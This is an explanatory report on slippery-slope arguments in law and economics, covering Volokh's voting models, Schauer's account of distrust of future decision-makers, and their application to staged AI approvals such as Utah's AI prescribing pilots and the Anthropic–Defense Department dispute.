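# How One Policy Step Makes the Next More Likely: Legal Theories of the Slippery Slope and Their Application to AI

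## What a slippery-slope claim says, and the AI decisions it is applied to

Someone making a slippery-slope argument accepts, at least for the sake of discussion, that a proposed step is tolerable, but objects that it will make a later, worse step more likely. People across the political spectrum make such arguments about free speech, abortion, euthanasia, gun control and surveillance. Critics often dismiss these arguments as fallacies. A few scholars, chiefly the law professors Frederick Schauer and Eugene Volokh and the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, have instead treated them as predictions about how people and institutions behave, which may be right in some cases and wrong in others.

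People now also make slippery-slope arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and governments tend to approve AI systems in stages, often starting with a few users or close human supervision, and critics of one stage may worry less about it than about the next. Opponents of AI safety regulation can similarly argue that a modest reporting duty this year makes a licensing regime more likely later.

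### A, B and the mechanism between them

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) deliberately defines a slippery slope broadly, as any situation in which decision A, which a person might find appealing, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. A is the first step, B is the feared step, and 0 is the position before A. A mechanism is the concrete change in costs, attitudes, attention, political power or legal rules through which A makes B more likely. Slippage is the actual move from A to B when A helped cause it.

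On this definition B need not be "more of" A, and the route from one to the other need not run through many small steps or through logic at all. Someone who dreads B has the same reason to worry whether it arrives by precedent or by a change in the budget. What matters to that person, in Volokh's breakdown, is how good A is, how bad B is, and how likely A is to lead others to B. In symbols, A is worth supporting as long as

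value of A > [P(B if A) − P(B if not A)] × harm of B

where P stands for probability. The difference in the brackets is easy to get wrong. If B has a 10% chance of happening without A and a 15% chance with it, a critic may charge A with five percentage points of risk, not fifteen. If B is terrible enough, five points may still be too many.

A slippery-slope claim can rest on several mechanisms at once. Volokh's standard illustration is the fear that gun registration (A) will lead to gun confiscation (B). Registration might teach people to see gun ownership as a privilege that the state grants and can withdraw. It might seem too small a change to resist, and so pass as one of a series that adds up to confiscation. Its passage might give gun-control campaigners momentum with legislators. If registering is a nuisance, fewer people may buy guns, leaving fewer voters to fight confiscation. Registration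 also tells the government whose houses to search, which makes confiscation cheaper. Finally, it may change how the law applies. The US Constitution forbids the police to search every house in a town for guns, but an entry in a register might give a judge grounds to issue a warrant for one house. Volokh finds only the last two of these six mechanisms fairly plausible. *Slippery Slope June*, a serialised version of the article on The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog Volokh founded, adds that registration could make confiscation less likely, by rousing gun-rights groups or by disappointing voters who had expected registration to work.

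Each mechanism needs its own evidence, so rejecting the argument about changing attitudes does not refute the one about search warrants. Nor does listing six mechanisms make a slippery-slope claim six times as strong.

### The argument and the event

Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, find three parts in every slippery-slope argument: a first decision that seems acceptable, a later "danger case" that is clearly unacceptable, and a process by which accepting the first makes accepting the second more likely. They distinguish the argument, which is a conditional prediction, from the event it predicts. Either can occur without the other, because a legislature can slide into the danger case when nobody has warned of it, and people can warn for decades of a slide that doesn't happen.

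A persuasive warning may itself prevent the slide. Rizzo and Whitman compare it to an economist's forecast of recession. Once consumers believe the forecast, they change their spending, and the forecast becomes one of the causes of what happens next. Similarly, legislators convinced that legalising voluntary euthanasia would lead to involuntary euthanasia may never legalise the voluntary kind, so nobody observes the predicted slide. Volokh notes that a warning can also work after the public accepts A, because it has put people on guard and they organise against B when someone proposes it.

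This makes it hard to judge such arguments by their track record. If B never happened, the warning was not necessarily foolish, because it may have helped prevent B. But anyone whose prediction failed could say the same, so this possibility doesn't count in the argument's favour either. Observers can often get better evidence by checking the mechanism before B is due. They can find out whether a register exists, who may consult it, and how difficult a search would be with and without it.

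### Likelihood, and other people

The fallacy critics have in mind is the claim that B must follow from A. Someone who makes that claim, or who asks "where will it end?" without offering a mechanism, deserves the criticism. Rizzo and Whitman make the much weaker claim that one argument makes a later one more likely, though not necessarily highly likely. Such a claim can be correct without being reason enough to reject A. Volokh points out that societies accept police departments, even though creating a police force has in some places been an early step towards a police state. Most people judge that risk worth taking.

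A more searching objection grants that A makes B more likely, but holds that people can adopt A now and refuse B later if B is bad. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, because its proponents accuse people who make slippery-slope arguments of treating future decision-makers as machines that cannot say no. Volokh answers that the people who will decide on B are seldom exactly the people who are deciding on A, and they may not share the same fears. A voter may see a clear line between street cameras whose tapes the police wipe every day and street cameras with face recognition and a permanent archive, but the voter still needs to know whether other citizens, judges and legislators will stop at that line. B can be adopted even if only a minority of them change their minds, provided that minority holds the deciding votes.

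Volokh concedes that slippage would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics and had single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when a person who favours one end of a scale still likes the middle better than the far end. Suppose 30% of voters want no street cameras, 40% want cameras without archives or face recognition, and 30% want the full system. The middle group can vote with the enthusiasts to install cameras and afterwards with the opponents to keep the system limited. As long as nobody's views change, the middle position holds. That position becomes unstable when some people like it least. For example, some might prefer to spend nothing on cameras but, once the money is spent, want everything the cameras can do. Volokh calls such preferences multi-peaked and works out how they affect the vote.

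Voters also have limited time, and may choose not to study a question because learning about it would take more time and effort than it is worth to them. This is called rational ignorance. In Volokh's example, someone who knows nothing about peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, but believes that Congress gets such things right perhaps 70% of the time, can sensibly take the ban on peyote as a sign that it is dangerous. A judgment formed this way can change when the law does, so a voter who would have opposed B before A may not oppose it afterward.

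### Who takes the steps

Lawyers know the slippery slope best through precedent, where one court ruling leads to another. In *Collin v. Smith*, which Rizzo and Whitman discuss, a federal appeals court reasoned that if the village of Skokie, Illinois, could ban a Nazi march because of the trauma it would cause Holocaust survivors, later courts might have to allow bans on speech that merely provoked anger or dispute. Volokh describes three other kinds of slope besides this judicial-judicial one. A statute can lead to another statute, which is what James Madison feared when Virginia proposed a tax to support Christian ministers. A ruling can lead to a statute. The Supreme Court let police record, without a warrant, the telephone numbers a suspect dialled, and when Congress debated the tracking of internet use some twenty years later, most people on both sides took that ruling as their starting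 point. Statutes can also lead to a ruling. When the Supreme Court first allowed suits for wrongful death under general maritime law, it pointed to the many state and federal statutes that already allowed them elsewhere.

For AI, two further kinds of decision-maker matter at least as much. One is the administrative agency, which can widen or narrow what is permitted without a new statute. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports a case of narrowing, in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority told technology firms in November 2026 that calling themselves mere providers of AI agents does not exempt them from needing authorisation. The other is the company that owns the model, which decides who may use it and on what terms, with no vote and often no hearing. A theory built on swing voters does not automatically apply to such a company.

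### Access, autonomy and integration

Approvals of AI widen in three directions: access (who may use a system), autonomy (how much the system may do without human approval), and integration (how deeply other systems and institutions depend on it).

Access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, widened within a single year. About 50 partner organisations had it in early April 2026, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards, as South China Morning Post reported in *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The generally available models block most cybersecurity work. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offered vetted security professionals Mythos itself, with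 less blocking, in three tiers. Access also narrowed when Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*.

The example of autonomy comes from Utah, which in October 2026 authorised a company called Nolla Health to let AI issue first-time prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages, with less physician review at each. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For up to 500 patients after that, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case later, at least once a week. In the last stage, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with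 physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so the AI could reach the last stage after about three months.

Integration is less visible because it often looks like ordinary product news. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* reports that in August the company built Mythos 5 into its own security product and promised it for other firms' defence tools. By the end of November, vetted government security teams could run the model inside the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive US government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). The same announcement shows why the first step is appealing. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used the model to review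 eight production systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. A firm that staffed its security work on that basis would find it expensive to go back to working without the model.

### Three questions to ask of any claim

A slippery-slope claim must show that A made B more likely, and these sequences so far show only that B followed A. This report tests each claim with three questions: what did A change, did that change influence someone whose decision mattered, and would B have happened anyway?

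The test can be tried on Utah, which had taken an earlier step. In January 2026 an AI chatbot called Doctronic began renewing existing prescriptions there, with doctors reviewing every order at first. If that pilot is A and the acne prescriptions are B, A did not create the legal power to approve B. Utah already had a scheme, which it calls a regulatory sandbox, that lets officials waive laws for promising AI companies. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) also noted that the federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The refill pilot may instead have made officials more confident about a second prescribing system, because they had now supervised one.

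The second question then concerns those officials rather than the doctors. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a board of five AI specialists, none of them a physician, oversaw the refill pilot. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board wrote in March to ask for a halt, but the pilot continued. If the pilot had changed opinions among Utah's doctors, the change would have mattered little unless it influenced the people with the power to approve.

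Slippery-slope claims most often fail on the last question. A common cause is a factor that brings about both A and B without A causing B, and in AI the obvious candidate is that the systems keep improving. A regulator who would never have let a weak system prescribe may approve a strong one even without an earlier pilot. A shared agenda can also be a common cause, and Utah's sandbox exists to let such products in. Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI too, which suggests a cause broader than one pilot in Utah, though officials there may also have been watching Utah. The Mythos sequence is ambiguous in the same way, because partners received Mythos Preview in April, while government teams received a different model, Mythos 5.2, in November.

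Volokh also describes the opposite mistake, which is as easy to make. Once B is in place, people readily assume that large social forces made it certain, when an early choice may have led to B rather than another outcome. Gun registration came before confiscation in England, New York City and Australia. Volokh admits that nobody can be sure registration helped cause confiscation there, but he thinks it likely because owners who complied with registration had made confiscation easier to carry out. He relies on this explanation as well as the order of events. For the Utah pilots, comparable evidence would be a record of what the officials learned from the refills and whether they relied on it when they approved the acne prescriptions.

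## Schauer: distrust of future decision-makers

Volokh calls Frederick Schauer's *Slippery Slopes* (Harvard Law Review, 1985) the leading law review article on the subject. Schauer specialised in free speech law, where people often defend a speaker they despise because they worry about what officials would do with the power to silence that speaker. His account of slippery slopes reflects a similar worry. Even if a rule is sound and the people who wrote it know exactly where it stops, other people will have to apply it.

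The philosopher David Mayo describes Schauer's scheme in some detail in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*. Schauer's "instant case", a tolerable solution to a problem people face now, corresponds to A. His "danger case", a term that Rizzo and Whitman borrowed, corresponds to B. Even the instant case is a change from the status quo, since otherwise there would be no debate about it.

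### Complaints that only look like slippery slopes

Schauer distinguished slippery slope arguments from several other objections that also involve a case at hand and a possible worse case later. The simplest is an objection to the case at hand itself. For example, a critic can explain what is wrong with censoring *Hamlet* without arguing that it would lead to something worse.

Schauer calls another objection "excess breadth." Suppose a government bans the publication of plans for a hydrogen bomb because publishing them could endanger the public. Most people would accept the ban. But the same reason would also justify banning an article arguing that seatbelts are dangerous, since readers might stop wearing them. The reason is already too broad when the government adopts the ban, so the objection doesn't require any prediction about future officials. The government can answer it by finding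 a narrower reason.

A complaint about added authority concerns who decides. If an appeals court rules that six jurors are enough for a criminal trial, someone may accept six and not particularly fear a later drop to five, but still object that the court has given itself the power to set the size of juries.

Schauer argues that in a true slippery-slope argument, words can distinguish the instant case from the danger case, but adopting the first still makes the second more likely. Better drafting may therefore not be enough. In a passage Volokh quotes, Schauer points out that a rule criticized as too broad can always be narrowed, but that narrowing it does not defeat a slippery-slope objection. The critic already accepts that the rule excludes the danger case, but doubts that the exclusion will last.

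Mayo thinks Schauer draws these lines too sharply. Someone who objects to a court taking charge of jury size probably does so because the court might later allow juries that really are too small, so the objection is a kind of slippery-slope argument. Mayo compares a parent in a supermarket queue who hesitates to let a child choose a chocolate bar. The parent may fear bad choices later or fear giving up the right to choose, and it hardly matters which. Excess breadth is also harder to identify outside the courts. Judges must give reasons, and critics can examine how broadly those reasons apply, but a grandparent who buys one grandchild an expensive present may set a precedent without stating any reason. Volokh goes further and counts both excess breadth and added authority as slippery slopes, because in each case someone opposes A on the ground that it might lead to B.

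Schauer's categories are still useful because they call for different remedies. A government can rewrite a reason that is too broad, and it can address added authority by leaving the decision with someone else. Neither remedy does much to stop a future official from ignoring a clear rule.

### The people who will apply the rule

Schauer holds that a slippery-slope claim needs either imprecise language or limited comprehension. Imprecise language gives later decision-makers discretion. A law that permits "voluntary" euthanasia may be easy to apply to a lucid patient who has repeatedly asked to die, but much harder when the patient is depressed or the family is pressing for a decision. Legislators sometimes choose such words on purpose. Whitman and Rizzo note in *Paternalist Slopes* that vague language lets a legislature leave a disagreement to agencies and judges instead of settling it.

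Limited comprehension is a failing in the reader. However clear the wording of a rule, someone who was not present when it was made may not understand why the line was there, and so may not see that a new case crosses it. Schauer also allows for failures of will. He suggests that people who adopt a principle may foresee weaker moments in which they would be unwilling to apply a distinction they now understand and favour, just as people trying to give up smoking keep no cigarettes in the house. Bias has a similar effect. An official who understands the line well but dislikes a speaker can usually find some reason why the speech falls on the wrong side of it.

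All of these are claims about how certain people will behave, so they need evidence. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes Schauer as writing that many slippery-slope claims are exaggerated and that whoever makes one must provide "the necessary empirical support". A gap in the rules is dangerous only if someone is likely to use it. The same post quotes an example from the legal scholar Andrew Koppelman. The US government's power to tax income would in theory let it take 100%, which would wreck the economy, but nobody worries about this because no Congress has any reason to do it.

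The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, describes a case with good evidence for a slippery slope. A counsellor tells Bob, an alcoholic who has been sober for two years, not to have even one drink at an office party. Many people drink at parties without becoming alcoholics, so the advice would be too cautious for most of them. It is sound for Bob because his earlier attempts to have just one drink repeatedly ended in heavy drinking. LaFollette concludes that this history is enough to justify the advice and the counsellor could drop the talk of slopes. He seems to overlook that the history matters because it shows how one acceptable drink leads to others. But he is right that the argument would be weak without the history.

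Volokh accepts that later judges may misread a rule but denies that slippage depends on it. His example is the US Supreme Court's treatment of free speech. In the 1930s and early 1940s, the Court protected political advocacy unless it created a "clear and present danger" of serious harm. In 1948 it extended the protection to entertainment, largely because the line between informing people and entertaining them was too hard to draw, and it later protected much sexual material. Some of the justices who took the later steps did so because they preferred the result, and they might have agreed that they were going further than the earlier justices wanted.

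This possibility makes A riskier than Schauer's account implies. Clearer wording and better-trained officials reduce the risk of misreading, but they do little about a successor who reads the rule correctly and disagrees with it. Volokh doubts that a judge can do much to prevent B by writing "this decision should not lead to B" into an opinion, since later judges who favour B may not be swayed. Assessing the risk of A therefore requires considering both what successors are likely to want and how well they are likely to understand the rule.

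### Slopes that run both ways

Schauer also observed that the slope may be slippery in both directions. Later judges can misread a decision to forbid something as easily as a decision to allow it. Suppose a court refuses to let the government suppress the bomb plans because it fears that later courts would then let the government suppress milder material. A careless later court might take the refusal to mean that danger never justifies a ban, and let a newspaper publish the route of a troopship in wartime.

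LaFollette illustrates this with a deliberately silly example. Someone warns two devoted parents not to go out to dinner without their children, because one selfish evening will lead to another until they have spent the college fund on a cruise. One could just as easily warn them that staying home will start a habit of neglecting each other. LaFollette borrows Schauer's phrase "undifferentiated risk aversion" for the tendency to consider only the dangers of change.

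The comparison given earlier, between the value of A and the added risk of B, therefore needs another term. If C is a bad result that refusing A makes more likely, then A is worth supporting as long as

value of A + [P(C if not A) − P(C if A)] × harm of C > [P(B if A) − P(B if not A)] × harm of B

If accepting A adds five percentage points to the chance of B, refusing it adds five points to the chance of C, and B and C are equally bad, the two slopes cancel and A can be judged on its own merits. A debater can easily invent an opposite slope, but that does not show that the two are equally likely. Bob could say that refusing a drink would leave him feeling so deprived that he would binge the next week, and his counsellor could reply that this has never happened.

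### Whether tomorrow's voters deserve less trust

Someone committed to democracy may find this distrust offensive. In Volokh's account, critics ask why a legal system that protects the ideas people cherish today won't protect them tomorrow. This is the automaton objection with an appeal to democracy added. Someone who is content to let today's voters and legislators decide about A seems to need a special reason to think that next year's will be less sensible.

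Whitman and Rizzo give the same answer as Volokh, that the "we" who decide later may be different people. They also borrow the philosopher Bernard Williams's contrast between reasonable distinctions, which have a sensible argument behind them, and effective distinctions, which hold up in practice. A distinction can have one quality without the other. For example, a voting age of eighteen is fairly arbitrary but remains stable, while a careful distinction between two kinds of surveillance may be abandoned in the first emergency.

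The reply shows that someone can consistently trust today's voters without trusting tomorrow's, but it does not show that tomorrow's will be worse. LaFollette quotes an American preacher who warned in 1846 that if black men were freed, they might become governors, legislators and judges. The preacher was roughly right about who would later hold office, but wrong to think it a danger. Distrust of successors can be prudent, but it can also be just a wish to keep other people from deciding, and the argument has the same form in both cases.

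### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over the company's limits on military use of its Claude models. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Department wanted to use the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic refused the Department's terms and publicly criticised its position. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. It also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with it.

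Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked these measures. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Her order left the Department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (the newsletter Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). Anthropic had also brought a separate, narrower case in the federal appeals court in Washington (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026). In late September that court ruled against Anthropic, finding "ample support" for the supply-chain label, with one judge dissenting, and the company was weighing its options (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).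 The Washington court does not hear appeals from California, so its ruling did not itself overturn Lin's.

The dispute could have been about present uses of Claude or about trust in whoever would use it later. If the Department had particular weapons or surveillance projects in mind and Anthropic thought them wrong, the company was objecting to the instant case, and no theory of slippery slopes is needed to explain its objection. If the Department only wanted to keep its options open, Anthropic was objecting to what later officials might do with the permission. TechRadar's description fits the first reading better, though a reporter might use the same words about a customer who only wanted the right to decide.

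A contract makes the two readings hard to separate because its terms also bind future officers. One test is whether Anthropic would have dropped its limits in return for a firm promise about current projects. If so, it was worried about present uses; if not, it distrusted the people who might come next. The reported facts suggest that the disagreement was at least partly about present uses, but each side also had good reason not to leave future choices to the other.

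Anthropic's strongest argument uses everything on Schauer's list. "Surveillance" and "autonomous" are imprecise words, and a future official under pressure could read any limit built on them narrowly. Officers in the field may not understand when a model is likely to fail. A promise to stay within the law would help only while the law, and the government's reading of it, stayed the same. Volokh's point also applies, since a later administration might understand the old limits and still want the surveillance. To complete the argument, Anthropic would need more than a general suspicion of soldiers. It would need evidence about the Department in particular, such as how it has treated earlier restrictions on similar tools.

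The Department can object that voters choose the government that commands the armed forces and can remove it, but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The company's limits will also need interpreting, and in five years the people interpreting them may not be those who wrote them. A later management could decide mid-operation that some use counts as autonomous and withdraw its consent. If the Department accepts one supplier's veto, other suppliers may ask for their own. This is also a slippery-slope argument, in the opposite direction, and it needs evidence just as much.

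Neither side had to trust the other over the use of Claude itself, because Anthropic could decline the work and the Department could buy from someone else. This weakens the Department's case for going further, since it could protect itself without punishing Anthropic. The Department's best answer is that refusing to buy Claude directly may not be enough, because contractors could build the model into products that the military depends on. That would justify keeping Claude out of military systems, but it is harder to see how it would justify stopping contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

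The appeals court's ruling is now a possible first step itself. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the decision rests on a broad reading of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Department. A critic could make any of Schauer's complaints about the ruling. Its reading of the Act may already cover suppliers who pose no real threat, which would be excess breadth. It may leave too much to the Department's judgment, which would be added authority. Or it may be right about Anthropic and still make it easier for a later official to use the label to punish a supplier for complaining. One could test that last claim by checking whether new designations follow contract disputes, and whether suppliers who would once have objected in public now keep quiet.

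## Volokh: how a first step changes who supports the second

Schauer worried about people who misread a rule or lack the will to keep to it. Volokh shows that policy can slide from A to B even when everyone understands both proposals and nobody changes their opinion of them. This requires only a group of voters who like A least. They vote against B when the alternative is to do nothing, but vote for it once the alternative is A.

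### Why the middle usually holds

In the earlier single-peaked example, voters split 30, 40 and 30% between no street cameras (0), limited cameras (A) and cameras with archives and face recognition (B). The policy stops at A because the moderates hold the swing vote. A is even more stable if any change in the law needs 55% of the vote, the threshold Volokh uses in his later examples because a bill must usually pass two chambers and get an executive's signature, and because legislatures tend to favour the status quo. The limited cameras pass with 70%, but a later proposal to expand or remove them gets only 30%.

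Volokh considers this picture a sensible first approximation of politics and suspects that it explains some of the scepticism about slippery slopes.

The model supports an even stronger sceptical claim, that when everyone's preferences are single-peaked, enacting A can reduce the vote for B but cannot increase it. People who like B best vote for it whether or not A has been enacted. Some moderates might accept B if the only alternative were no cameras at all, but once they have A they have no reason to.

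### The street-camera vote

Volokh then takes the cost of the cameras into account. If they were free, 20% of the public would want none, 20% would want the limited system and 60% would want the full one. But 30% of each of the last two groups think either system would cost too much. So before the government buys anything, only 14% of the public have the limited system as their first choice, and 42% the full one. The other 44% would rather have no cameras, 20% on principle and 24% because of the cost.

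Three options can be ranked in six ways, which gives six possible groups of voters. "Yes" in the table means the group votes for the move.

| Group | Ranking, best to worst | Attitude | Share | 0 to A | A to B | 0 to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, A, B | As little surveillance as possible (20%), or limited cameras would be fine but cost too much (6%) | 26% | No | No | No |
| 2 | 0, B, A | Cameras cost too much, but if we pay for them we should get full use of them | 18% | No | Yes | No |
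| 3 | A, 0, B | Limited cameras and definitely no more | 14% | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | A, B, 0 | Limited cameras and definitely no less | 0% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | B, 0, A | The full system or nothing | 0% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | B, A, 0 | As much surveillance as possible, whatever it costs | 42% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | | **Vote in favour** | | **56%** | **60%** | **42%** |

These are the figures in the Harvard Law Review, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cost-Lowering Slippery Slopes as Multi-Peaked Preferences Slippery Slopes* reprints them unchanged.

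A proposal to go straight to the full system fails with 42% support. The limited system passes with 56%, from groups 3 and 6. A few years later, someone proposes adding archives and face recognition to the existing cameras, and this passes with 60%, from groups 2 and 6. Group 2 had voted against the cameras because of the expense, although it always thought they were more useful with archives than without. Now that the government has paid for the cameras, group 2 votes for the additions.

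Group 3 regrets its vote. Its members wanted the limited system, liked the full one least, and supplied the votes that got the first cameras installed. Had they all voted no, A would have received only 42%, and they would have kept their second choice, a city without cameras. A would have lost if just over 1% of the electorate had switched sides.

Multi-peaked preferences move the policy from A to B, and the sunk cost of the cameras then prevents repeal. On the rankings in the table, groups 1, 2 and 3 all prefer no cameras (0) to the full system (B). Together they make up 58% of voters, enough to repeal B and start the sequence again. Volokh explains in a footnote that repeal fails because group 2 no longer prefers 0 to B once the money is spent. Taking the cameras down will not bring the money back, so group 2 changes its overall ranking even though no one's view of surveillance has changed.

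### How many multi-peaked voters it takes

The table also yields a general rule. Groups 4, 5 and 6 vote for B when the alternative is 0. Groups 2, 5 and 6 vote for it when the alternative is A. As long as the rankings stay the same, the effect of A on the vote for B is therefore

change in the vote for B = share of group 2 − share of group 4

People in group 4 would accept B over nothing, but A satisfies them. In Volokh's camera example this group is empty, so B gains group 2's 18 points without losing any. In another example, about a lightly enforced marijuana ban that leads to a strict one, he gives the six groups 10, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 30% of the vote. Once A is in place, group 4 stops supporting B and group 2 starts, so the vote for B rises from 50% to 60%. If the sizes of groups 2 and 4 were swapped, A would make B less likely.

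A also has to pass first. Group 6, which wants as much as possible, votes for both steps, and group 1, which wants as little as possible, votes for neither. Each of the other groups votes for exactly one, so both steps can reach 55% only if group 6 is at least ten percentage points larger than group 1. The camera example meets this condition, with 42% in group 6 and 26% in group 1. If the two groups are the same size, this kind of slippage cannot happen, however many people dislike the compromise.

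Volokh points out that the multi-peaked voters can be a tiny minority. If 54% of voters are in group 6, 42% in group 1 and 2% each in groups 2 and 3, a direct move to B falls one point short, but A passes with 56% and B then passes with 56% too. He regards this breakdown as less plausible than his main examples. It is also weak evidence of a special danger in A, because a proposal one point short of passing could get through for many other reasons.

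*Do Something Politics and Double Peaked Policy Preferences* reports that many Americans have such preferences, at least when they think current policy is handling a problem badly. They want the government to "do something", so they prefer both a liberal and a conservative alternative to a moderate status quo. Such preferences were less common on issues where people disagreed about the goal. These surveys show that real voters can have the kind of preferences Volokh's model assumes, but for a different reason. The respondents dislike a middle policy because they think it is failing, whereas Group 2 wants to expand the cameras even if they work well.

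There is also some evidence that informed voters come closer to the single-peaked ideal. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) compared people's rankings before and after Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary citizens learn about an issue and discuss it together. The rankings moved closer to single-peakedness, especially on issues that had received less public attention. Discussion may therefore make some slopes less slippery, particularly where people had not thought much about the middle option. It would probably do less to change group 2, whose members rationally want more use out of equipment they have already paid for.

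### The full list of mechanisms

Besides cost-lowering, Volokh describes three reasons why people might like the compromise least, all of which fit the same voting model. He also describes four mechanisms that work differently.

| Mechanism | How A makes B more likely | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-lowering | A provides equipment, information, experience or legal powers that make B cheaper to carry out | Multi-peaked preferences |
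| Enforcement need | People evade A, and some who never liked A would rather enforce it strictly than see it flouted | Multi-peaked preferences |
| Equality | A treats similar people or cases differently, and some voters or judges would rather have B than that | Multi-peaked preferences |
| Administration cost | The line A draws is hard to apply, so people abandon it for a simpler and broader rule | Multi-peaked preferences |
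| Attitude-altering | People take the existence of A as a sign that the reasons for it are sound, and apply those reasons to B | Limited knowledge of the issue |
| Small-change tolerance | Each step seems too minor to fight, though together they amount to B | Limited time and attention |
| Political power | A strengthens the people who want B or weakens those who oppose it | A change in who has influence |
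| Political momentum | A's success makes its backers look powerful, so legislators are less willing to oppose them on B | Limited knowledge of a movement's strength |

Judges, rather than voters, may hold the multi-peaked preferences. A legislature may like the compromise, A, best, while the judges who review it would accept either extreme but think A unconstitutional. The legislators then choose A, and the judges may move the law to B.

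Attitude-altering slopes, unlike the one in the camera example, require people to change their views after A. Volokh traces this change to bounded rationality, the limits on how much information people can gather and use. A voter who infers from the ban that peyote is dangerous is using what Volokh calls the is-ought heuristic. Small-change tolerance comes from the same limits, but it doesn't require persuasion, because people don't look closely at each step.

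Momentum is easy to confuse with a change in attitudes, because both involve drawing a conclusion from A's success. A voter whose attitude has changed thinks that A was probably a good idea, so B probably is too. A legislator impressed by momentum may still think both policies are foolish, but believes that the people who won on A will probably win on B and that opposing them could be politically damaging.

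Volokh's claim that slippage is unlikely among rational, informed voters with single-peaked preferences also depends on the assumption that A leaves everyone's political influence about the same. A might create an industry whose owners and employees then campaign for B, or discourage an activity so that fewer people are left to defend it. B may then gain a majority because the electorate has changed, even if every voter is perfectly informed and keeps the same opinions. Volokh himself says that this mechanism does not require multi-peaked preferences.

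The mechanisms can also work together. Volokh imagines a law that people easily evade, followed by a proposal to close the loophole. Some voters support the proposal because they dislike evasion, and others because the first law persuaded them that its aims were right. Others don't care enough about a minor amendment to resist it. None of these groups would have to be large enough to pass the proposal by itself.

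### When voters see the slope coming

Group 3 in the camera example could avoid its regret by looking ahead. If its members are certain that the limited cameras (A) will lead to the full system (B), a vote for A is in effect a vote for B, so they should vote no. The slippage in Volokh's example therefore happens only if group 3 fails to foresee what group 2 will do or decides that the risk is worth taking.

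If group 3 votes against A to avoid B, A gets 42% and fails, and the city has no cameras although 56% of voters would prefer limited cameras to none. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, the loss when a beneficial A is rejected only because some of its supporters fear B. Group 3 wants A with a reliable promise that B will not follow, but nobody can give it that promise. Volokh suggests several ways to make such a promise more credible, including constitutional rights that rule out B.

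A majority for A does not by itself prove that there was a loss, because the 56% might want the cameras only slightly while opponents care a great deal. But there can be a loss even if B was never likely, since an unfounded fear of B defeats A as effectively as a justified one.

Few voters can work out the size of group 2 or predict what campaigners will propose next. Volokh therefore suggests that people who strongly oppose B adopt a rebuttable presumption against even small changes in certain areas of policy. Under this rule of thumb, they would oppose any A in those areas unless there is evidence that it is very good in itself or very unlikely to lead to B.

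Volokh argues that the harms of a modest first step, A, include the added chance that it leads to a second step, B. If someone thinks B is fifty times as bad as A is good, raising the chance of B by two percentage points cancels the entire benefit of A. The smaller A's benefit, the less added risk is needed to outweigh it. This reverses the usual advice that a measure with small benefits is worth trying if it does little harm, since people might learn something from it.

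Volokh defends a similar presumption against proposals from groups known to want B. He calls it the ad hominem heuristic, because it judges a proposal partly by who supports it. Voters may not know how A will affect later votes, but they often know which groups are backing it and what else those groups want. He thinks this helps explain why the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Rifle Association fight measures that look harmless to most people. The strategy can backfire, because a gun-rights group that opposes every modest restriction may look extreme, and voters may then suspect that its own modest proposals are first steps towards something larger.

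Both presumptions protect people from slippage but make the inefficiency more common, because they defeat many proposals that would not have led to B along with those that would. Volokh considers the objection that political systems already contain enough obstacles to change, and that adding these presumptions would make people too cautious. He also cites the philosopher David Enoch, who argues that people are bad at telling sound slippery-slope arguments from unsound ones and would do better to reject them all. Volokh disagrees with both because, he argues, voters can save time with simple rules and take cues from interest groups that study policy more closely. But interest groups often have reasons to exaggerate the danger, since alarm brings in members and donations. The presumption seems easier to defend when B would be very hard to reverse and someone can name the mechanism that would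 lead to it.

### A theory that is hard to test

Volokh's percentages are invented, and he calls his examples stylized. He claims only that slippage can happen under plausible conditions. He writes that the analysis "cries out for empirical research" but adds that such research is hard to do. He wanted to include case studies but left them out because it is generally very difficult to tell whether B would have happened without A, and he feared the cases would cause more controversy than they settled.

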